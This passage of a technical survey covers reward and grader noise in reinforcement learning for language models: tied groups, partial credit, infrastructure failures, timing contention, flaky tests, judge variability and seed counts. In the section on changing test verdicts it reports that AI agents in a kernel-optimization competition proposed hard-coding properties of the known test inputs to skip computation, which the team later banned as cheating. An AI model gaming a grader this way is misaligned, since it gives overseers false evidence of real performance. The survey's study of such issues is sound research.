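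Nie and colleagues trained a model using group-average advantages. It scored 25.5% on GSM8K before training, 28.4% after training with groups of four, and 81.7% after training with groups of eight. The larger groups used twice as many attempts per task, but the size of the difference suggests that ties had limited learning in the smaller groups.

### Learning from tied groups

Another approach gives tied groups advantages of their own. Nie and colleagues replace the group average with a fixed reference:

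advantage = 2 × reward − 1

When every pass gets +1 and every fail gets −1, whatever the rest of the group did, a group that failed entirely still produces an update. That update makes all the attempted texts less probable, which leaves more probability for other texts, including correct ones. On average, updates from such groups provably raise the chance that at least one of G attempts will pass.

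| Group size | Advantage | Seeds | Average accuracy on GSM8K | Range over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Group average | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| 4 | Fixed reference | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| 8 | Group average | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| 8 | Fixed reference | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

The fixed reference did better at both sizes, but most of its lead disappeared with groups of eight, and its results varied much more between seeds. The starting accuracy of 25.5% is also strangely low, since an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the *ReDit* experiments scored 84.9% on GSM8K before any training. Perhaps the newer model lost points mostly for the format or length of its answers, and training fixed that. If so, the gain might not be as large on tasks that the model really cannot solve.

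A fixed reference also loses the protection of the group average. If a broken grader fails all eight attempts, the group average gives them advantages of zero, so the error doesn't affect the update, but a fixed reference gives them all −1, even the correct ones. Differences in difficulty between tasks also add noise to the update again.

Other methods search for better attempts instead. When every attempt at a problem fails, Hu and colleagues take the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and have the model continue it in a later batch. On its own, this raised average accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 tries by 1.2 points. A bonus for correct solutions that differ from earlier ones raised the two measures by 4.0 and 4.2 points. This bonus breaks ties within groups where every attempt passes. *VH-GPO* (2026) hands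 a failed attempt to a stronger model, which tries to recover from where the first model left off. This works only if the stronger model can solve the task and the environment can return to an earlier state.

### Partial credit

Partial credit can break ties without extra attempts. At a pass rate of 10%, the formula from *Prism-GRPO* implies that pass-or-fail rewards need 1.76 times as many attempts per usable group of eight as a graded reward that never ties, and 2.91 times as many with groups of four. But this calculation counts a group as usable whenever its rewards differ, and a noisy quality score makes rewards differ even among equally good attempts.

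In the medical study, the best graded reward raised accuracy from 36.2% to 50.2%. Ahmadi and colleagues did not train a model on the all-or-nothing reward, so their results don't isolate the effect of partial credit. With another partial-credit reward, a weighted sum of the criteria, accuracy reached only 39.6%. How a reward grades partial success seems to matter at least as much as whether it gives partial credit at all.

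A graded formula can also leave most attempts at zero. When Ahmadi and colleagues re-scored the 6,000 answers with a formula that gives credit only above a threshold, 10% had rewards above zero. With a formula that subtracts heavily for undesirable content, 34% did. Multiplying parts of a score has a similar effect. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a model to find mistakes in records of other agents' work, and multiplied its score on the correct steps by its score on the mistaken ones. On a record of a failed task, the product stayed at zero until the model caught at least one real mistake, so whole groups of attempts tied at zero. To address this, the paper based 30% of the reward on a simpler question, whether the task as a whole had succeeded.

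Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) gives wrong answers a bonus for using the required format, solely to keep groups of wrong answers from tying. Rewards in such a group may differ mainly because of formatting, and GRPO's division enlarges even a small bonus. Once every attempt has the right format, the bonus no longer breaks the tie. Pu and colleagues object to partial credit more generally, because it can reward progress along a path that does not lead to a solution. Rewarding fast but wrong code is an example from the running task.

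Partial credit is safest when it measures a step that a full solution also needs. For the speed-up task, the share of tests passed is therefore a better basis for partial credit than the speed of a wrong program. However, a program can pass many easy tests with an approach that will never pass the rest.

### Leaving out infrastructure failures

Zeros caused by broken machines need a different remedy, because they are unrelated to the quality of the attempt. In the group of eight programs from the first section, suppose the timing machine crashes on attempt 8, the 70-second program, and the grader records zero. The attempt's advantage drops from +0.20 to −0.06, the lowest in the group, so the update discourages the best program most. The group average also falls from 0.10 to 0.06, which makes the other seven programs look better than they are.

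Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *iCoder-27B*, found that a model they were training to design chips and write GPU kernels was learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own mistakes. They therefore exclude attempts that the grader could not judge. Replacing each missing reward with the group average would make the rewards seem less spread out. Two such replacements in a group of eight lower the sample standard deviation by 15%, which makes the six valid advantages 18% too large.

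Pu and colleagues likewise remove attempts that failed because of a server fault before calculating the group's average and standard deviation, while failures caused by the agent still score zero. In Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues rerun an attempt after an infrastructure failure and use the new result whatever it is. Wrong output, running out of memory and exceeding the time limit count as the agent's failures. With the medical grader, by contrast, an answer lost credit for a criterion if the judge failed to return a valid verdict after several tries.

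Time limits are the hardest case because a slow machine and a slow agent can both exceed them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of a benchmark for command-line agents, grades whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of these unfinished attempts pass. An automatic zero would have wrongly failed that 11.8%. *What Broke & Why* similarly advises against giving the full penalty to answers cut off by a length limit.

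Excluding every timeout is an overcorrection. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* leaves attempts out of the group's statistics if they exceed the limit on time, steps or text length. If these attempts also contribute nothing to the update, a wrong answer can get a negative advantage, but running out of time carries no penalty. A model could then learn to keep working on hard tasks until the limit instead of submitting an answer.

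## How much does a grader vary when the attempt stays the same?

A crash can remove an entire reward, but graders also vary when nothing crashes. The same program can take 80 milliseconds in one run and 100 in the next, and a language model can give the same essay a 3 and then a 4. Re-scoring an unchanged attempt changes the result by less than 1% with some timers and by most of the scale with some other graders.

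### Timing on a busy machine

Timers usually measure wall-clock time, which keeps running while a program waits. Several programs may take turns on the same processor core, and programs on different cores still compete for memory. A program's measured time therefore depends on what else the machine is doing. Chambon and colleagues cite an extreme case from PIE, an earlier dataset of program edits, in which a program appeared to run 1.91 times as fast as identical code.

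The problem gets worse if the grader shares its machines with the model generating attempts. To test that arrangement, Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs 425 times across 23 problems and ranked every result against the same human solutions. On average, a program's best and worst ranks were 41.2 percentile points apart, enough to move it from the fastest 30% to the slowest 30%. On the worst problem, the gap was 73.7 points.

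The standard deviation of a program's rank was 2.1 points on a separate service that reserves processor cores for each job, compared with 11.0 on the training machines. Isolating jobs this way reduced the noise roughly fivefold, although the two measurements covered different numbers of problems. The 41.2-point gap is a range, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2.1-point standard deviation. The highest and lowest of 20 normally distributed readings are typically about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 2.1 corresponds to a gap of about 8 points.

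Chambon and colleagues tried to correct the noisy local timings afterwards by fitting four kinds of formula to 36,660 pairs of local and isolated timings. On problems left out of the fit, all four predicted the isolated timing less accurately than guessing the average.

Timing noise also made some problems look more informative than they were. The researchers wanted to train only on problems whose tests differed enough in running time to be informative. By local timing, 81.1% of problems qualified, but by isolated timing only 48.2% did. The extra spread in the local times probably came from contention, because a difference in machine speed alone would have changed all the times in proportion and left the relative spread the same.

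Heavier load stopped many programs from finishing. With no added load, 294 of 724 local timing jobs failed to complete, and 613 failed when background work demanded twice the machine's processor capacity. Seven training runs with local timing ran out of memory and ended after 160 to 1,620 of their 5,000 planned steps.

### Drift

Isolated machines also change, but more slowly, as operators replace processors, update the sandbox software and move jobs between data centres. These changes can affect a percentile reward because it compares a new timing with stored timings of human solutions, which may be months old.

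Chambon and colleagues reran the human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times each. Rankings based on the stored times had a correlation of only 0.54 with rankings based on fresh ones. On 29 of the 33 problems the stored times shifted the ranks in the same direction, by 19.6 points on average. A simple formula captured most of the change:

current time = 0.63 × stored time + 0.053 seconds

The new machines computed faster but had a larger fixed overhead, so a test that once took 1 second now took about 0.68 seconds, while one that once took 0.1 seconds now took about 0.12. No single conversion factor would have worked for both. After the researchers converted the stored times with a formula, the correlation rose to 0.96.

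A later repeat gave nearly the same slope, but the fixed part had dropped from 53 to 38 milliseconds. A difference of 15 milliseconds can affect scores because the fastest human solutions often finish in a small fraction of a second. When Chambon and colleagues lowered the fixed part by about that much in an evaluation of CWM, the share of programs that counted as correct and among the fastest 10% fell from 38.8% to 1.2%.

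Scoring the same attempt twice within an hour would not reveal drift, because both scores would contain nearly the same error. Drift behaves like scoring distortion over an hour and more like noise over several months.

The isolated service also had short periods in which it failed more often. When it returned no usable result, the system reran the test locally. The system treated local timings as unreliable, so it recorded a speed test that succeeded locally as a 10-second timeout. During the worst period, about 80 training steps long, up to 41.6% of executions ran locally, and the average reward fell to 0.02, compared with 0.34 across the whole run. At the worst recorded step, the service returned no outright errors, only results that the system could not interpret, so a monitor that counted errors would have missed the problem.

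### Two timings that did not share their noise

If a busy machine slows everything on it, timing two programs side by side should cancel the slowdown. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, relied on this idea during a 12-day competition to speed up three programs on RNGD, an AI chip made by FuriosaAI. A team of AI agents wrote the programs. The system judged each change by submitting the new version and the current best version one second apart, in alternating order.

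The noise did not cancel, because the two errors in each pair were almost uncorrelated (−0.001 over 1,354 pairs). Only 35% of the pairs that Chun could time had run simultaneously. As an earlier section showed, a second timing with an independent error makes the ratio of the two times about 1.4 times as noisy as a single timing, so pairing gave no benefit beyond the extra repetitions.

Chun looked for a cause of the noise and didn't find one. The time of day, the waiting time in the queue, other teams' jobs and the team's own second job each changed readings by at most 70 cycles, on programs whose final versions took at least 36,000 cycles. The job scheduler did not report which chip had run a job, so the noise could have come from the shared servers or from the chip.

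Changing what the grader counted made a much larger difference. The chip has two halves, and the host computer starts one slightly after the other. In four out of five runs, this delay was between 6,400 and 17,800 cycles. The competition's first grader timed both halves in a single window, so it counted the delay as running time. Reruns of one program a few minutes apart differed by a median of 8.5%, while reruns of the other two differed by less than 1%. A later grader timed each half separately, and the standard deviation for the program that had varied most was 0.64% of its running time.

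### Tests that change their verdict

Correctness tests can be noisy too. A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code, for instance because the result depends on which of two parallel operations finishes first, on a network connection or on today's date. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the maintainers repaired 19 tasks that had flaky or badly specified parts. They do not say how many were flaky, and a bad specification distorts scores rather than making them noisy.

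Modest flakiness can do considerable harm in training. Suppose a test wrongly fails correct code 10% of the time, and all eight attempts in a group are correct. They should all get the same reward, but in 57% of such groups at least one attempt fails. If exactly one fails, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.47, the same as if it were the only wrong attempt of the eight.

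Fresh random inputs also make a grader vary, and they contributed to the changed verdicts in Accelerate Bench. A program with a rare bug passes until an input triggers it.

Fixed inputs remove this noise, but they allow cheating. In Chun's competition, the agents proposed hard-coding properties of the known test inputs so that a program could skip part of the calculation. The team accepted these shortcuts at first, then banned them as cheating. When the organisers introduced a grader with different inputs, Chun estimated that six of the ten shortcuts would fail.

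Rerunning the tests shows whether they are flaky, but not whether the task is broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken.

### Memory limits and timeouts

An agent that writes and runs code usually works in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processor time. Container software lets users set both the share it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports setting both to the amount recommended for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A momentary rise in memory use could then kill an attempt, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors.

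Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. The table shows three of them.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented nearly two thirds of the infrastructure errors but hardly changed the success rate. Most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway, so their scores of zero were correct even though infrastructure errors caused them.

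Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so preventing errors can't account for more than 2 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rise to agents using methods that only work with plenty of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large data-analysis packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Loosening the limit therefore removes spurious failures at first, and then makes the tasks easier.

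Anthropic got the 6-point spread by running new attempts under each setting, instead of re-scoring old ones, and comparing averages over a whole benchmark, so it does not measure grading noise in a single reward. During training, all attempts in a group normally have the same limit, so only random effects matter, such as a brief memory spike that kills one attempt but not another. Re-scoring the finished attempts would not reveal these effects, because they occur while the agent is still working. The effect of extra memory also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, whose programming tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

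Time limits can add noise in the same way if the machine's speed or the model's response speed varies. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model, but has not measured the effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for choosing limits and now allows eight hours for every task, a limit that the strongest models rarely or never exceed.

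### Model judges

A language-model judge normally chooses the words of its verdict with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, which in principle makes its verdict repeatable.

In practice, setting the temperature to 0 removes only part of the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same judgments with two OpenAI models. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini's flipped 13.9%. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini's verdict on one question still flipped half of the time.

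*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, compared temperature 0.7 with temperature 0 for 11 judges. Random sampling of words accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge.

A grader's consistency also depends on the type of question. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature 0 and gave identical scores to 94% of them. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that repeated marking at temperature 0 was dependable for structured physics questions but not for essays marked as a whole. An essay mark combines many small judgments, so there are more points at which a slight difference can change the result.

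Letting the judge reason first may make its verdicts vary more. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a judge assess 400 code changes five times each against fixed lists of criteria. The verdicts varied more when the judge reasoned at medium effort than when it answered directly. The comparison did not measure accuracy.

A grader can be consistent without being accurate. In the physics study, the judge ranked the essays in a similar order each time, but the correlation with the human ranking stayed between −0.07 and 0.26. Training on such a judge's scores would consistently reward the qualities it scores highly, even if human graders don't.

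The effect of grader noise on training depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between attempts by one model. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores had a correlation of about 0.88 with the true level of flattery at every temperature. That correlation may not hold in training, where a group may contain eight similar responses with one score each. The responses in the test came from three widely separated levels (−3, 0 and +3), and averaging five scores removed much of the noise.

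*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scores records of agents' work on ten dimensions. When the same judge scored the same record twice, the two scores differed by an average of 0.09 across the dimensions. When the same agent did the same task twice, the scores differed by an average of 0.13, which includes the judge's noise. If the errors are roughly normal, the ratio of the squared differences suggests that the judge contributed about half of the variance between two attempts. This estimate is rough because some of the averages come from very few pairs.

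### Same text, different arithmetic

Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order of additions can change a sum slightly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that runs a language model groups requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The score a language model gives an attempt may therefore depend on which other requests arrived at the same time. The difference is usually tiny, but it can grow in a network with many layers, or change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

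*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) measured this effect with a grader that doesn't sample words. The study trained a model to be funny in conversation. For the reward, a second model read the conversation and calculated the probability that the listener's next reply would begin with laughter. The score was the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats, so a difference of 1 nat changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7.

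Scoring the same 200 conversations repeatedly, one request at a time, gave exactly the same result in 81% of pairs. The difference over all pairs had a standard deviation of 1.19 nats, so the other 19% must have differed by a root mean square of about 2.7 nats, or a factor of 15 in probability. A quick check of a few conversations would probably find no change and miss this noise.

Larson then switched on batch-invariant serving, which is meant to keep the arithmetic for one request the same whatever else is in the batch. The standard deviation fell 10.7-fold to 0.11 nats, and 98% of pairs matched exactly. But with 200 requests in progress at once, repeated scores differed with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.7 nats whether the setting was on or off. Individual pairs differed by up to 14 nats, about three quarters of the reward's full scale.

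Larson's training system sends 24 requests at once, so its noise probably lies between these two conditions, but the study did not measure it. The result shows that testing a grader one request at a time can make it look far more repeatable than it is under a training load.

### Coarse scales and a measure of consistency

Judges score in discrete steps, so when an answer falls between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, a small change in the judge's assessment can move the reward by a quarter of its range.

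Scores that count events have the same problem when there are few events. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, rescoring a record typically changed a count by one. That changes the score by less than 0.02 for the behaviour with the most opportunities, typically 64 per record, but would change it by 0.25 for a behaviour with four.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a framework from Huawei Cloud for training agents, includes a measure of repeatability for choosing a judge. The judge scores every attempt several times on a scale from 0 to 1, and then

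scoring consistency = 1 − 4 × average variance of the repeated scores of one attempt

The variance of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/4, so the factor of 4 makes consistency range from 0 to 1. Consistency is 1 if the judge always gives an attempt the same score, and 0 if it gives every attempt 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. A pass-or-fail judge that passes each attempt 90% of the time has a variance of 0.09 and a consistency of 0.64.

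The formula measures variance around the average of the repeated scores, which makes the judge look more consistent when there are few repeats. With two scorings per attempt, the formula captures half of the true variance on average, so the same judge would appear to have a consistency of 0.82.

A high value can also be misleading, because the measure doesn't account for how far apart the attempts are. The eight equally good programs in an earlier section had timing noise of 0.015 in reward. Their scoring consistency would be 0.999, although every difference between their rewards was noise. *AgentOmnia* also compares the judge's rankings, and the signs and sizes of the resulting advantages, with those from trusted labels. It requires a minimum value on each measure, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

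### Shared and independent errors

Subtracting the group average removes an error only if every attempt in the group has the same one. Suppose each reward has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two attempts in a group of G have correlation ρ. The error that remains in the advantage, before any division, has

variance = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (1 − 1/G)

A 3% timing error on a 90-second program causes an error of 0.027 in the reward. In a group of eight, subtracting the group's mean reward reduces this to 0.025 if the errors are independent, 0.018 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.008 if it is 0.9.

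| Source of error | Do attempts in a group share it? |
|---|---|
| Slow drift in the machine's speed | Mostly, if the grader times them close together |
| Brief contention or scheduling delays | Only if they slow all attempts equally |
| Flaky tests | Usually not |
| How strict the judge is in general | Yes, if one judge scores the whole group |
| Random drawing of the judge's words | No |
| Rounding that depends on the batch | Probably not, since each request is affected differently |

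Chambon and colleagues rely on the first row. They time attempts at the same problem close together and discard attempts more than 30 training steps old, which improved scores by 5%. Retrying a failed timing can undo part of this benefit, because the machine's speed may have changed since the grader timed the other attempts. Chun's pairs were uncorrelated, so even timings submitted a second apart may share no noise.

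*RubricAtlas* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of error in judges. It used two language models to score 989 research reports, and one scored them 8.0 points lower on average than the other did. That difference would cancel within a group if the same judge scored every attempt. When one judge scored 100 of the reports again, individual scores varied with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and subtracting the group average would not remove that variation. The second scoring used shorter wording for some criteria, so some of the variation may come from the wording rather than chance.

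The same source of error can also affect some attempts and not others. If the grader draws one set of random inputs for the whole group, an unusual input affects only the programs that mishandle it. If the grader uses a new list of criteria for each task, leaving out a criterion lowers the scores of only the attempts that would have met it. Similarly, when all attempts have the same memory limit, it affects only those that come close to it.

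An error that affects all attempts equally may not cancel if the scoring formula has a pass mark. Suppose the machine runs 6% slow while it times the eight programs from the first section. If the reward is the fraction of time saved, all advantages grow by 6% and the order stays the same. If a program must instead save at least 10% to pass, attempts 6, 7 and 8 should all pass. But the measured times for attempts 6 and 7 are 95.4 and 90.1 seconds, so both fail, and the update discourages two programs that it should have encouraged.

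## How do repeated runs separate noise from real differences?

A single score doesn't show how much of it is luck. To find out, researchers have to repeat part of the process and keep the rest fixed. For the program that takes 100 seconds, they can time a finished rewrite again, have the same model write another rewrite, or train the model again with a new seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

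| Repeat | Keep fixed | Sources of variation in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The attempt | Grading noise |
| Attempt and scoring | The model's weights | Grading noise, the model's behaviour |
| Training, attempts and scoring | The training method and the tasks | Grading noise, the model's behaviour, randomness in training |

Each row includes the variation in the row above it, so subtracting the variance of the row above gives the variance that the new row adds. Standard deviations can't be subtracted this way. If single scores of fresh attempts have a variance of 0.012, and re-scorings of one attempt have a variance of 0.004, the model's behaviour accounts for the other 0.008.

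### Scoring each attempt more than once

Suppose a model makes K attempts at one task and the grader scores each of them M times. Three quantities separate the noise from the real differences:

W = average over attempts of [sum of (score − attempt's mean)² / (M − 1)]

V = sum over attempts of (attempt's mean − overall mean)² / (K − 1)

B = V − W/M

W, the within-attempt variance, estimates the grading noise. V, the variance of the attempts' mean scores, overstates the real differences because each mean of M scores contains an error with variance W/M. Subtracting W/M from V gives B, the estimated variance of the attempts' expected scores.

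Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

reliability of one score = B / (B + W)

reliability of an average of m scores = B / (B + W/m)

Here are five hypothetical rewrites of the program, each timed twice with a poor timer whose errors are about 8%.

| Attempt | First score | Second score | Mean | Variance of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
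| 2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.0098 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.0032 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.0018 |

The mean scores have a variance of 0.010, and the last column averages 0.004, which is the noise variance of a single score. Averaging two scores per attempt halves the noise variance, so the true variance between attempts is 0.010 − 0.004/2 = 0.008. A single score therefore has a reliability of 0.008/(0.008 + 0.004), or 0.67. Averaging four scores reduces the noise variance to 0.001 and raises the reliability to 0.008/(0.008 + 0.001), or 0.89.

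Reliability is also the expected correlation between two independent scorings of the same attempts. A single score from the first section's 3% timer has a reliability of about 0.91 in the group of eight programs, but only 0.67 among the seven slower ones.

All K attempts should be at the same task, because reliability rises with the spread of the attempts. If half of them came from the program whose rewrites save 60% on average and half from the one whose rewrites save 10%, the gap between the programs would raise the reliability to about 0.99, even though training doesn't use that gap.

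If the attempts are nearly equal, B can come out negative by chance. Researchers usually report negative estimates as zero, which is sensible for one group but makes the average over many groups too high.

### Judging frozen programs again

Liu and colleagues re-scored finished work in this way on Accelerate Bench, where an agent's overall score is the average percentage of running time it saves on 32 scientific programs. They ran two agents, one based on GPT-6 Astra and one on Hy4-Preview, three times on every task. Then they took 96 programs from the first agent and 77 from the second, left them unchanged, and scored each one twice more. This step used no model, so the agents' behaviour could not add variation.

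| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen programs | 96 | 77 |
| Standard deviation of the overall score when re-judged | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation between three independent runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
| Median variation of a program's speedup | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Programs whose correctness verdict changed | 3 | 7 |

Grading accounts for about a third of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's runs (the ratio of the variances is 1.45²/2.48², or about 0.34), and differences in what the agent did account for the rest. The same calculation for Hy4-Preview gives about an eighth, although the re-judging left out 19 of its 96 programs.

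These shares are very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's ratio runs from 0.07 to 3.30. A true share cannot exceed 1, so the data are compatible with grading noise causing anywhere from 7% to all of the variance. The re-judging figure is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.04 points, but most of the uncertainty comes from having only three independent runs.

A minority of programs must cause most of the noise, because the typical 3% variation in speedup can't explain an error of 1.45 points. If every program ran twice as fast as the original and varied by 3%, the average over 32 tasks would vary by only about 0.3 points. The three changed verdicts alone could produce an error of about 1.1 points if each changed a reward by 0.5. Erratic timings can matter as much, since re-judging 64 of the programs on another machine gave errors of 1.4 and 1.6 points from timing alone.

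This noise would affect training more than the benchmark, because training uses the reward for each attempt rather than an average over 32 tasks. If errors are independent between tasks, an error of 1.45 points in the average corresponds to an error of about 8 points in a single reward, or 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most rewards would have much smaller errors, and a few would have much larger ones.

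### Making fresh attempts

A model's behaviour also changes when it tries the same task again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the combined variation in 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks scored with unit tests. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, and ran each pairing ten times at each of two temperature settings.

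The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, one model solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, but individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. In one run, it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

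An average over 500 tasks hides most of the variation between runs on a single task. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If results on different tasks are independent, the variance between runs on a single task averages 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The variance of all the pass-or-fail results, across both tasks and runs, is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. So roughly half of the variance came from the model passing and failing the same task on different tries, and the other half came from differences in difficulty between tasks.

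In the same study, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in a random set of five tries and 15.5% all five times. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks on which a group of five tries would contain both passes and fails, which could make the group useful for training.

Bjarnason and colleagues did not re-score frozen attempts, so their results cannot show how much of the variation came from the tests.

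### When the grader contains another model

In some systems it is less obvious which part counts as the attempt. Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms*, trained a model to write instructions for a simulated robot arm. A second model, which they did not train, turned each instruction into a program. The simulator ran the program, and a checker gave a reward of 1 if the cubes appeared to be in the right places and 0 otherwise.

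The model in training is scored on the instruction it writes, so everything after that, including the second model's choices, is part of the scoring. Huang and colleagues had the second model write five programs for each instruction and averaged the five rewards. Of 640 instructions, 269 got five zeros, 69 got five ones and 302 (47%) got a mixture. For each of those 302, any single program would have given a reward different from the average.

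If an instruction leads to a passing program 40% of the time, averaging five independent rewards lowers the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.22.

The counts also show that the instructions differed in their underlying pass rates. About 33% of all programs passed. If every instruction had that pass rate, about 86% of the instructions would have received mixed rewards, but only 47% did. If the pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, the counts imply a reliability of about 0.5 for one program and 0.8 for the average of five. These figures combine two tasks and 20 training steps, so the reliability within one training group may be lower.

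### How many training runs does a comparison need?

Re-scoring and fresh attempts test a model that has already been trained. To compare training methods, such as rewards with and without rounding, researchers have to repeat the training, because random choices during training can make the same method produce different models.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book that earlier sections called *What Broke & Why*, gives the standard formula for the number of runs:

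n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds for each method, σ is the standard deviation of the final score between seeds, and Δ is the true difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. At the spread of about 5 points that Verma measured, the results are:

| True gain | Seeds for each method |
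|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

The number of seeds needed to distinguish a gain from noise quadruples when the gain is half as large or the spread between seeds is twice as large. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with weights stored in 4 bits varied about a third as much between seeds as the standard version, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7.

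To compare training methods, the formula needs the standard deviation between training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set, because neither measures this. Bjarnason and colleagues use the same formula with their median spread of 1.5 points and find that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent. Their runs repeat the test rather than the training, so nine runs could show that one finished model beats another, but not that its training method is better.

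### Repeated launches with timing rewards

Chambon and colleagues repeated some of their speed-reward experiments to measure the variation between training runs. They tried to fix the random seeds and used the same problems in the same order, but the runs still diverged. Attempts finished at different times, the timer gave different readings, and the system dropped different tied groups.

They measured how far each run's score was from the average for its training recipe and pooled these deviations across recipes. The table gives the 95% intervals for a single run's score, in percentage points. p₁₀₀ measures correctness alone, while p₅₀ and p₃₀ also require speed.

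| Model and training steps | p₁₀₀ | p₅₀ | p₃₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 5,000 steps | ±1.9 | ±1.7 | ±1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 10,000 steps | ±1.4 | ±1.4 | ±1.1 |
| CWM 32B, 5,000 steps | ±1.1 | ±4.4 | ±4.2 |
| CWM 32B, 10,000 steps | ±1.1 | ±1.4 | ±1.5 |

The difference between two single runs includes the error from both, so its interval is √2 times as wide as the interval for one run. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 10,000 steps, that gives 2.0 points for p₁₀₀ and 1.6 for p₃₀, the thresholds used in earlier sections to judge these experiments.

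An interval of ±1.4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7. At that spread, the formula gives about two runs per method to detect a 2-point gain, compared with 99 at Verma's spread of 5 points, so no single number of seeds suits every project.

The spread also changes during training. For CWM, the p₅₀ interval shrank from ±4.4 points halfway through to ±1.4 at the end. Two runs of the same recipe may therefore look quite different at 5,000 steps but finish close together, so an early comparison needs its own noise estimate.

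### Resampling the tasks

Repeated training runs normally use the same test tasks, so they show whether a method would score similarly again on those tasks, but not on others. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. If one model always gets 50 right and another always gets 52, repeated runs would show no noise. But with a fresh set of 100 questions, each model's score would typically shift by about five, so a two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

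The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without new tasks. It draws a test set of the same size from the existing tasks, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the score and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these scores estimates how much the score would change with different tasks of the same kind.

Chambon and colleagues resampled their 302 test problems and obtained a bootstrap interval of ±4.3 points for CWM's p₅₀ after 10,000 steps. This interval suits claims about two finished models on similar problems. Repeated launches gave an interval of ±1.4 points, which suits claims about these 302 problems.

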